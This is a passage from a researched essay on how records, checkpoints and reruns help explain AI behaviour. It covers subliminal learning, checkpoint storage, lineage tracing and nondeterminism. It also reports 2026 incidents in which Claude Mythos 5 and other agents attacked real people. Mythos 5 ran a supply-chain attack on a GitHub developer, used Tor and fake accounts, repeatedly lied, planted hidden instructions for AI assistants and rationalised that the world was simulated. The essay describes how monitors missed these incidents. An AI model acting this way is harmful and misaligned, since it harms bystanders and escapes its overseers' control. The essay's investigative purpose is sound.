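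The close match is less impressive than it looks, because He took the spread of the changes, the noise in the tests and the share of working children from the same runs. The match shows that selection among undirected changes would have been enough to produce the rise, but not that it did.

He's analysis also suggests that self-editing helped by giving selection more working candidates to choose from. There was no sign that better agents made better changes. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working child, compared with 33 percent when the original agent did the editing. The original agent's success rate fell from 42 percent in the first half of the run to 23 percent in the second, as its descendants became less like it.

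### Why the feedback may still have been useful

The test detects only a special benefit to the task that prompted the change, so it misses improvements that help everywhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions called for general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures in two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. That could be a very good idea, but He's measure would not register the benefit if it helped equally with all tasks. The data are also limited, because the system tested each agent only once and most agents in the Polyglot runs attempted just ten tasks.

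He's own experiments show that feedback can guide a change. A small language model followed a page of written instructions, was given a question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions corrected the answer to that question 52 percent of the time and the model's other wrong answers 27 percent of the time. But they also made many right answers wrong, and the overall score fell by 19 points on average. When He planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many failures had a common cause, the rewrites raised the score by 5.4 points.

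The model's explanations of its failures were less reliable than its repairs. One planted rule told it to write numbers in words, so it answered "five" where the marking program required "5". In half of the 12 cases of this kind, the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, when following the rule had caused it. Anyone who relied on those diagnoses in a log would get a clear but false account of the cause. None of the 12 rewrites removed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

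Records of unsuccessful attempts were useful too. In some rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the failed task with a goal that its designers had written, such as stopping agents from running out of room for text in the middle of a task. Six children given this goal worked well enough for a longer test, and all six had the problem less often than their parents. An archive of only these survivors would have made the goal look like a complete success. But producing them took 34 attempts, a success rate of 18 percent, compared with 40 percent for other attempts. When He counted every attempt, the goal raised the chance of getting a working child with less of the problem by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be luck.

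This was possible because the system had chosen its prompts at random. If it had picked the failures that looked easiest to fix, a high repair rate would have revealed little about the feedback, however detailed the logs. The bacterial experiments had no such shortcut, and just the replays done by daily transfer took about a year and a half. Many self-improving AI systems already select failures to learn from and save their results task by task. As He points out, these systems could randomise the selection with little extra effort, but this has to happen during the run because it can't be added to the logs afterwards.

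## How complete are the records of AI development?

Developers can't add most records after a run, so they have to decide what to save before they know what they will need to explain. Even the most thorough developers save only part of what happens in a run.

### What a full record would contain

| Part of the record | What it would help to explain | What tends to happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and their order | What the model could have learned, and when | The data often survive; the order survives only if someone logs it or can regenerate it |
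| Code and settings | How each example changed the weights | Usually well kept |
| Random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices | The starting weights and the attempts a model happened to make | Tiny, but easy to overlook |
| Checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared | Heavily thinned out |
| Reward signals | Which behaviour training encouraged | Averages outlast the scores of single attempts |
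| Transcripts | What the model did | Some developers keep hundreds of millions, mostly unread |
| Deployment settings, such as standing instructions and tools | Why the same weights behave differently in two products | Scattered among the companies that use the model |
| Later use, including altered copies | Where a behaviour spread | Mostly out of the developer's sight once the weights are public |

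Developers rarely publish a list of what they keep, so the last column is a rough guide. Transcripts matter more than their place in the table suggests, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which the transcripts record. Deleting the transcripts of such a training run therefore deletes its training data.

### The size of a checkpoint

Developers keep only some checkpoints because they are big. Training usually stores each weight in 2 bytes. The optimizer, which calculates how far to move each weight, needs another 12 bytes per weight for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its recent gradients. A full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per weight, according to *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training. That comes to 98 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights and 14 terabytes for one with a trillion.

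The weights, a seventh of the total, are enough to run or examine an old version of a model. Resuming training from that point also requires the optimizer state, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that the first training stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, ran for 1,413,814 steps. Saving a full checkpoint after every step would have taken about 139 petabytes, or 139 million gigabytes. Saving only the weights would have taken 20 petabytes. Saving a full checkpoint every 500 steps would have taken 277 terabytes, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

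Saving checkpoints also slows training, so developers typically do it every few hundred steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025). Its compression method shrinks the weights sixteenfold and the optimizer's numbers twofold, but at those rates a complete set of checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B would still fill about 61 petabytes. Developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from hardware failures. The training of Meta's Llama 3.1 crashed about eight times a day. Recovery requires only the latest good checkpoint, so a developer who saves them for no other purpose has little reason to keep the older ones.

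Records can still be useful when there are gaps between checkpoints. Lenski's laboratory froze samples of its bacteria only occasionally, but could still work out fairly closely when the first citrate eaters appeared. A developer could also fill a gap by rerunning the training steps between two checkpoints, if it can repeat them exactly.

Some later training takes much less storage to record. Developers often use a method called LoRA to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of data). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical add-on contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original, so a developer could keep a great many versions.

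### Open and closed archives

A few projects publish nearly everything. Pythia, a family of small language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, comes with its training data and checkpoints from throughout training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does the same for its Olmo models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a study by outside researchers, could therefore examine 20 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from before the first training step to the end of the first training stage. In October 2026 Ai2 also released Olmo-core 3, its training software for larger models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss project that publishes its data, its code and a checkpoint for each stage of later training.

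Marin, an open laboratory, promises to document every step in real time, including mistakes. Its system logs settings, code versions, datasets and measurements, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). These records are more useful than a description of the finished recipe because the recipe can change during training. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-weight model describes how training became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps and how the team altered the run to fix it. Someone with only the final settings would be wrong about how most of the earlier training was done.

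The models with these archives aren't the strongest available. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model beat its fully open rivals but scored a few points below the best models whose makers publish only the weights. The leading commercial models are even harder to study from outside because their makers publish neither weights nor training data.

Closed developers may still keep very full records. When Anthropic investigated a fault in the reasoning of one of its Claude models in 2026, it could go back through its production models and their training data as far as the Claude 4 series. Outsiders can't tell how complete Anthropic's archive is or how its rivals' archives compare.

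### Family trees with missing parents

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the record of those changes depends largely on what people volunteer. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, lets uploaders name the model theirs was derived from but doesn't require it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the entries for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 recorded links between a parent model and a child fine-tuned from it. Some families ran to nearly 40 generations. A child's model card, the page that describes what a model is and how its makers trained it, was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated.

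Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30 percent of the models on the site have a listed parent. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but a blank entry doesn't distinguish these from models whose parent is unknown. They also found that of 33,870 models identified as sources of others, 1,612 were no longer on the site. The loss of one of these, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, left 3,038 broken references.

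When a model's parent isn't recorded, researchers can often identify it from the weights, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly and close relatives therefore have similar weights. Similarity doesn't show which of two models came first, but upload dates usually do. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73 percent of documented pairs. Dates also help to distinguish successive checkpoints of one run from versions that a developer trained from one parent with different settings. Checkpoints that are close in time also have similar weights, whereas time and similarity are only weakly related among the separately trained versions.

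With rules of this kind, Horwitz and colleagues picked the right parent for 79, 80 and 85 percent of the models in three families, compared with 19 to 51 percent for an earlier method. This is impressive for single links, but errors compound over long lines of descent. If each link has an 80 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a line of five links has only a 33 percent chance of being entirely right. The test families also included only models with documented parents, and undocumented ones may be harder to trace.

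A model can also have several parents, because developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate how much each parent contributed. If a merged model is 60 percent A and 40 percent B, each of its weights is roughly 0.6 times the matching weight in A plus 0.4 times the one in B, so a sample of the weights is enough to recover the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true values. In a small test, their tool also named the correct parent for all 13 models whose ancestors were in its database. The tool is less reliable when someone wants to hide a model's origin, because researchers have found ways to disguise weights from such tests.

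### Descent through data

None of these methods can detect distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student gets the teacher's text but not its weights, so comparing their weights may show no relationship.

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's output can pick up a preference that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, in an experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends. Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "cat". They called this subliminal learning, and in their experiments it occurred when teacher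 and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

The proposed explanation is that whatever makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it produces. If a second model with the same starting weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the first model's did. It then also comes to favour cats, although a person checking the data would find only numbers.

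Later work shows that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but can occur when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia models that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, then measured how large the effect was in those students.

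| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is thus possible but usually very weak, although the largest rise in the last group was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. The gap between the first two rows is also a good reason to log the order of the data, because a different order removed most of the effect.

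In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a trait through ten generations of models in this way. They trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original base model on numbers it generated, another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first student and 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. A family tree based on weights would show all these models as children of the same base, but not how the trait passed from one to the next.

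The trait was also easy to overlook. The students had learned under the base model's usual system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. Without that prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving model on every question. Nief and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the prompt, so if a record left out the deployment settings, such a trait could seem to come and go at random.

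Subliminal learning is fragile, so a distilled model may not have inherited its teacher's quirks. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, though Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that its strength varies with the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, showed no effect. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of the numbers got through the filter, so the rate of decline they found may not be typical. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may acquire the preference or only the concept of an owl. Neither is close to being a goal that a model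 pursues over many steps.

Ordinary distillation, in which the text visibly shows the teacher's habits, is a more obvious route for such a goal, and researchers can sometimes trace it from outside. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that it is hard to tell from a model alone whether it learned from a teacher, but easier when the model can be compared with an earlier checkpoint. The method looks for the candidate teacher whose outputs the newer version has come to favour most. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that needs only the models' current answers. It picked the right teacher for every tested model that descended from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, even after other groups had trained the students further, though the right teacher was always on the list of candidates.

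A developer could avoid much of this investigation by recording which model, if any, wrote each piece of its training data. This is easy for text the developer generated itself but close to impossible for text from the web, where models write a growing share and few people label it as model-written.

### Transcripts that nobody had read

A record can also exist for months before anyone notices what is in it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet.

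The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026, so the evidence had existed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Human readers could not have done this, because at one minute per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts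 and about 4,000 years to read the full set.

The result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weak evidence about misconduct that left no trace of internet access, because the first scan didn't check for it. Automated readers can also be misled. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the most serious incident. In that case Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's staff had at first accepted much the same account, reporting in July that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. After a closer analysis, they concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

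The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned of its own incident from network traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in ten of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The activity began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when a security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents in real time. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

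Even a careful reader who read those transcripts one at a time could miss how one run affected another. In the July exercise, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. A later agent's transcript shows it picking up a ready-made account, but the reason the account existed is in a different run's transcript.

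## Can a training run or an agent's actions be repeated exactly?

When a record has gaps, a developer may be able to fill them by running the process again. A rerun can prove different things depending on how much of the original it keeps. An exact rerun starts from the same state and gives the same result bit for bit. A rerun with a new random seed follows the same procedure but with different random choices. A counterfactual rerun deliberately changes one thing to test whether that thing made a difference.

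### What each kind of rerun can prove

Suppose a company asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts. If the agent deletes them again in an exact rerun, the saved state held everything that decided the outcome. Engineers can then repeat the episode as often as they like and measure things that nobody recorded the first time, such as the model's internal activity just before the deletion. But an exact rerun doesn't identify the cause, because it reproduces the irrelevant circumstances along with the relevant ones. If the agent doesn't delete the accounts in the rerun, something outside the saved state affected the outcome.

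The engineers could rerun the same instructions fifty times with new seeds to see how often the agent makes the deletion. If it does so only once, that suggests a rare accident, but forty times suggests a habit. They could then remove the sentence "free as much space as you can" from the instructions and compare the rates to see whether the habit depends on it. Such comparisons usually need many runs of each version, because any edit, even a missing comma, alters the calculations slightly and may change a borderline decision.

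A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed the break-ins it had found by searching transcripts. In one of them, an internal research model attacked outsiders' accounts, realised that they were real and stopped. But when researchers resumed the episode from intermediate points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic suggests that it may have stopped the first time by luck.

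### Why the same model can give different answers

Computers round most of the numbers they work with. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers a computer can store are 8 apart. If it adds 1 to 100,000,000, it rounds the answer back to 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A language model adds up a great many numbers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), and adding them in a different order can change the results slightly.

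The shift is usually harmless. A model gives every possible next token a score, and at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model takes, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. For an agent, the choice might be whether to run a command.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the variation comes mainly from how servers group requests. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same question can therefore get one answer on a quiet server and another on a busy one. Willison (2025) points out that switching to another kind of chip therefore doesn't help. Engineers had commonly blamed parallel processing.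 A graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once, and if it added the results in whatever order they finished, the total could change from run to run. But the operations in a typical model rarely depend on which calculation finishes first.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In one of the company's speed tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

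Most products use a temperature above zero, so the model picks among likely tokens at random. This randomness is easier to deal with, because a seed determines the random choices and a developer can save it. With the seed, the full input and the kind of arithmetic Thinking Machines used, the developer can repeat a model's output exactly. A customer usually can't, because the provider controls the server.

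### Repeating a training run

In training, small differences can accumulate because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. An exact rerun needs the same data in the same order, the same seeds and the same software, and the processors must combine their results in a fixed order. Some developers have achieved this. Levanter, the training software used by the open laboratory Marin, produces identical weights each time on Google's TPU chips, even if a run stops and resumes.

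Repeating a run on different hardware is harder, because two kinds of chip may round the same sum differently or add its terms in a different order. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) address this by having the developer calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round the results. Two chips then nearly always agree. They can differ when a value lies almost halfway between two permitted numbers, so the developer logs which way it rounded in those cases, and anyone repeating the run follows the log. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, though only for an image classifier and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

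*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of every addition so that different chips produce the same results. If two parties still report different results for the same training run, they compare records to find the first step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation. Someone investigating a strange behaviour could use the same search to find where a rerun diverged from the original, without repeating the whole run twice.

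Timing makes reinforcement learning runs harder to repeat. Large systems often train asynchronously, with some machines generating attempts at tasks while others update the weights. By the time a slow attempt finishes, the weights that produced it may be several updates old. The order in which attempts reach the training machines depends on network delays and on how long each attempt takes. Random seeds don't control either of these, so a developer can't recreate such a run from its settings alone. But if the developer has kept every attempt, its reward and the order in which the attempts arrived, it can repeat the weight updates without generating the attempts again.

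The two groups of machines also tend to use different software, so they can disagree about how likely the model was to write a given token. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists this among the faults that engineers encounter. The training method assumes that the model is learning from its own behaviour, but a mismatch means that it is learning from a slightly different model's. Thinking Machines found that this could make training unstable, and that training stayed stable when both groups computed identical probabilities. In this case repeatability improved the training itself, which gives developers a reason to want it besides investigating accidents.

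Many reruns are still impractical because they take too much computing or time. Repeating a whole training run takes as much computing as the original, and a counterfactual comparison needs more than one run. Engineers therefore usually restart from a late checkpoint, which works only if the cause of the problem came after it. Agents' actions can also take a long time to repeat. Each run in the incidents that Anthropic assessed took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one in full 25 times would take 250 to 850 hours.

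An agent's interactions with people and websites are also hard to repeat, but here spending more money doesn't help. A customer who has already argued with an assistant can't respond as if the conversation were new. Prices change, websites block accounts, and a programmer who has received a suspicious message will treat the next one with more care. Developers can store the replies that an agent received and play them back, but the recording is useful only while the agent does the same things as before. If the agent sends a different message in a counterfactual rerun, the recording has no reply to it, so someone has to invent one.

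### How much depends on the seed

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much chance alone can change a model. They trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, using a new seed each time, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Versions of the same size learned at much the same pace and ended up with similar abilities, except for a few outliers whose training went wrong. One run is therefore a fair guide to how another would score on broad measures of ability.

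Particular behaviours can vary far more, even among versions with nearly identical scores on ordinary tests. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and changing only the seed. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on questions in which subject and object had changed places, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

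Emergent agency is probably more like the sentences with swapped subjects than the ordinary test, because training doesn't aim at it and developers may not measure it. The effect of data order on subliminal learning also supports this comparison. If a strange goal appears in one run but not in a second, the training recipe may produce it only some of the time, as with citrate eaters in the *E. coli* replays. Small tests make such differences harder to interpret. Verma's ranking, based on 36 samples, changed when the test grew to 500.

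### Using a rerun to rule out a cause

A rerun is often most useful for ruling out an explanation that looked obvious. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. An engineer who sees a similar decline might notice that the model's answers have grown until many hit the length limit. Answers that are cut off are usually wrong, so the engineer could suspect the limit. To test this, the engineer doubles the limit and runs the training again to see whether accuracy still falls.

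If accuracy collapses again, perhaps a hundred steps later than before, the old limit wasn't necessary for the collapse, though it may have affected the timing. The long answers may be another symptom of whatever went wrong. If accuracy holds up, the old limit is more likely to have caused the collapse. But the second run may have avoided it by chance, or the doubled limit may have helped for some other reason, such as changing which attempts earned a reward. Several runs at each limit would help show whether the difference was due to chance, but not why the doubled limit helped.

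### Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

The UK's AISI used counterfactual reruns to investigate the worst episode in its July 2026 exercise, in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, as was then standard in its tests of this kind, and ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

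The instructions for some of the challenges mistakenly put a network off limits even though the intended solution used it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, but they failed. It then inferred that the target system downloaded software from GitHub and searched the site for projects that might be connected to the target. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. It planned a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software in the hope that the target will install it. Mythos 5 used Tor and other relays to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and emailed the developer to urge approval.

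Another programmer looked at the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to write more comments and emails to make the change look safe. It called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, then tried to put the malicious code back in. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the page. The developer never accepted the change, and the attack went on until the model used up its token allowance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

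Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run independently had that same chance of going wrong, someone who repeated the exercise three times would see no unsanctioned actions about half the time, and would need 13 repetitions for a 95 percent chance of seeing them at least once. These figures are only a rough guide, because runs that share the live internet can affect one another, and agents in the exercise sometimes found accounts and messages that earlier agents had left behind.

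### Resuming the attack with an edited memory

While attacking the developer, Mythos 5 called the people it was dealing with "personas", which suggested an innocent explanation, that it thought they were characters in the exercise. If this false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

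An agent can keep only so much text in view, so during long tasks it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers generated such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added facts to it, as though the model had come across them earlier, and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the internet's replies, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach a real person.

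The added facts suggested or stated that the developer was a real human with no connection to the test, and that the model was working on the real internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of added facts, from zero to 16, with 25 samples for each. They also asked the model direct questions at the same point, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 would say more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 samples. In some of these it was still preparing a harmful step, so the attack may not have reached the developer's inbox every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in three of 25 samples (12 percent), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about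 3 to 31 percent.

These results rule out the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because nobody had told it that the developer was real. Knowing that a real person would suffer did not stop the attacks. An explicit prohibition stopped most of them, which shows that the model could respond to its summary. I hesitate to call this a goal of harming people, and nothing in the evidence points that way; the model seems to have been trying to finish its task. But its use of false identities and repeated deception was persistent goal-directed behaviour that nobody had designed.

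Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. It took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was bait, though many human programmers keep such a file. It noted that the project suited the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. Sometimes it cited the year 2026 as evidence that the world was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

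### Why some corrections worked better than others

Anthropic had run similar experiments on the separate incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Anthropic's edits help to interpret AISI's results.

| Incident | What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub project | 16 facts pointing to a real, unrelated developer | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 samples |
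| GitHub project | The same facts and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| PyPI package | Technical signs that the internet was real | Acted much as before |
| PyPI package | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of samples |
| PyPI package | A reminder of the task's limits, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90 percent |
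| PyPI package | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 percent |

Giving the model plain facts had different effects in the two investigations. A clear statement that the host was real ended the original plan in the PyPI case, while 16 facts about a real developer had no visible effect in the GitHub case. The position of the information may partly explain this. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model saw, whereas AISI put its facts in a summary of past work. The reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns, and Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. The incidents also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess until somebody tries both placements on the same transcript.

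The experiments on other models gave different results. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during one of Anthropic's tests, and had identified the company as real. When researchers reran the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The transcripts show AI models breaking into real systems in both cases, but the reruns suggest that the models needed different corrections.

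### What the simulations leave uncertain

None of AISI's repetitions was exact. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. The researchers replaced these with neutral terms before every experiment, including those with no added facts. The replies came from a model instead of GitHub. Each sample began with the attack well under way, which may have made the attack more likely to continue. A rerun from the start would avoid this, but would take far longer and might never reach the same developer.

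Models may also detect that they are in a simulation. AISI built 100 other simulated hacking tasks to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. But 89 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it is unclear whether it would behave better on the real internet.

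Newer Claude models did much better on these tasks, with a rate of 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic and AISI agree that the models improved, but not on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its samples, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, but more reruns of the same simulation won't separate them, because a model that would behave well anyway and one that behaves well only because it has spotted the test would produce the same result.

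Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish its tasks, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training process. Anthropic did have access, yet its investigation of the biased reasoning in the PyPI case found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in the reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis. Adding more alignment exercises to the training did reduce biased reasoning in a test that the exercises hadn't covered.

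## Can saved checkpoints show when a behaviour arose?

Anthropic could check whether Mythos 5's biased reasoning grew during training because it had kept the transcripts. But training transcripts cover only the tasks that a model worked on in training. With a saved checkpoint, engineers can load the model as it was at that point and give it a test devised later. They can also run the same test on a series of checkpoints and plot how often a behaviour occurs. This shows when the behaviour arose and takes far less computing than repeating the training.

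### First appearance, rapid growth and first detection

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 80 checkpoints from one training run and wants to know when its model began tampering with software tests. The developer gives every tenth checkpoint the same programming tasks and finds tampering in 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 50, 70 and 75 percent of attempts. The steepest rise is between the 50th and 60th checkpoints, so the developer tests the nine in between to narrow the interval.

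This history contains three dates that are easy to confuse: when the behaviour first appeared (by the 30th checkpoint), when it began to grow rapidly (after the 50th), and when somebody noticed it. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria, for instance, went unnoticed for months. The three events can have different causes. A few examples in the training data might introduce tampering, and an incidental reward might make it more common much later. Engineers who examine only what changed shortly before the first complaint could miss both causes.

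First appearance is the hardest of the three to establish, because a test that finds nothing may just have been too short. If a model tampers in 1 percent of its attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 attempts will include no tampering. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 attempts. Tests can therefore show that the behaviour had appeared by a certain checkpoint, but they can't rule out that it was already present at a low rate in earlier ones.

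Programmers often use a binary search to find the change that broke a piece of software. They test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough for about a thousand versions. The method assumes that each test gives the right answer and that the fault stays once it has appeared. A rare behaviour violates the first assumption because a test can miss it. After one false negative, the engineers discard the half of the training run in which the behaviour first appeared, and later tests never return to it.

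### A trait that rose, fell and rose again

Some behaviours also violate the second assumption. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* follows one through the open archive of Ai2's Olmo models. The behaviour was mentioning in written reasoning that the conversation might be a test. Models that suspect a test tend to refuse more harmful requests, which makes them look safer than they are. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful or manipulative requests, collected eight answers to each, and had another AI model look for mentions of a possible test.

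At the end of pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage, about 1.2 percent of the readable reasoning contained one. The rate rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It fell sharply after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. During reinforcement learning it rose again, by about half on average, and at least doubled on one set of requests.

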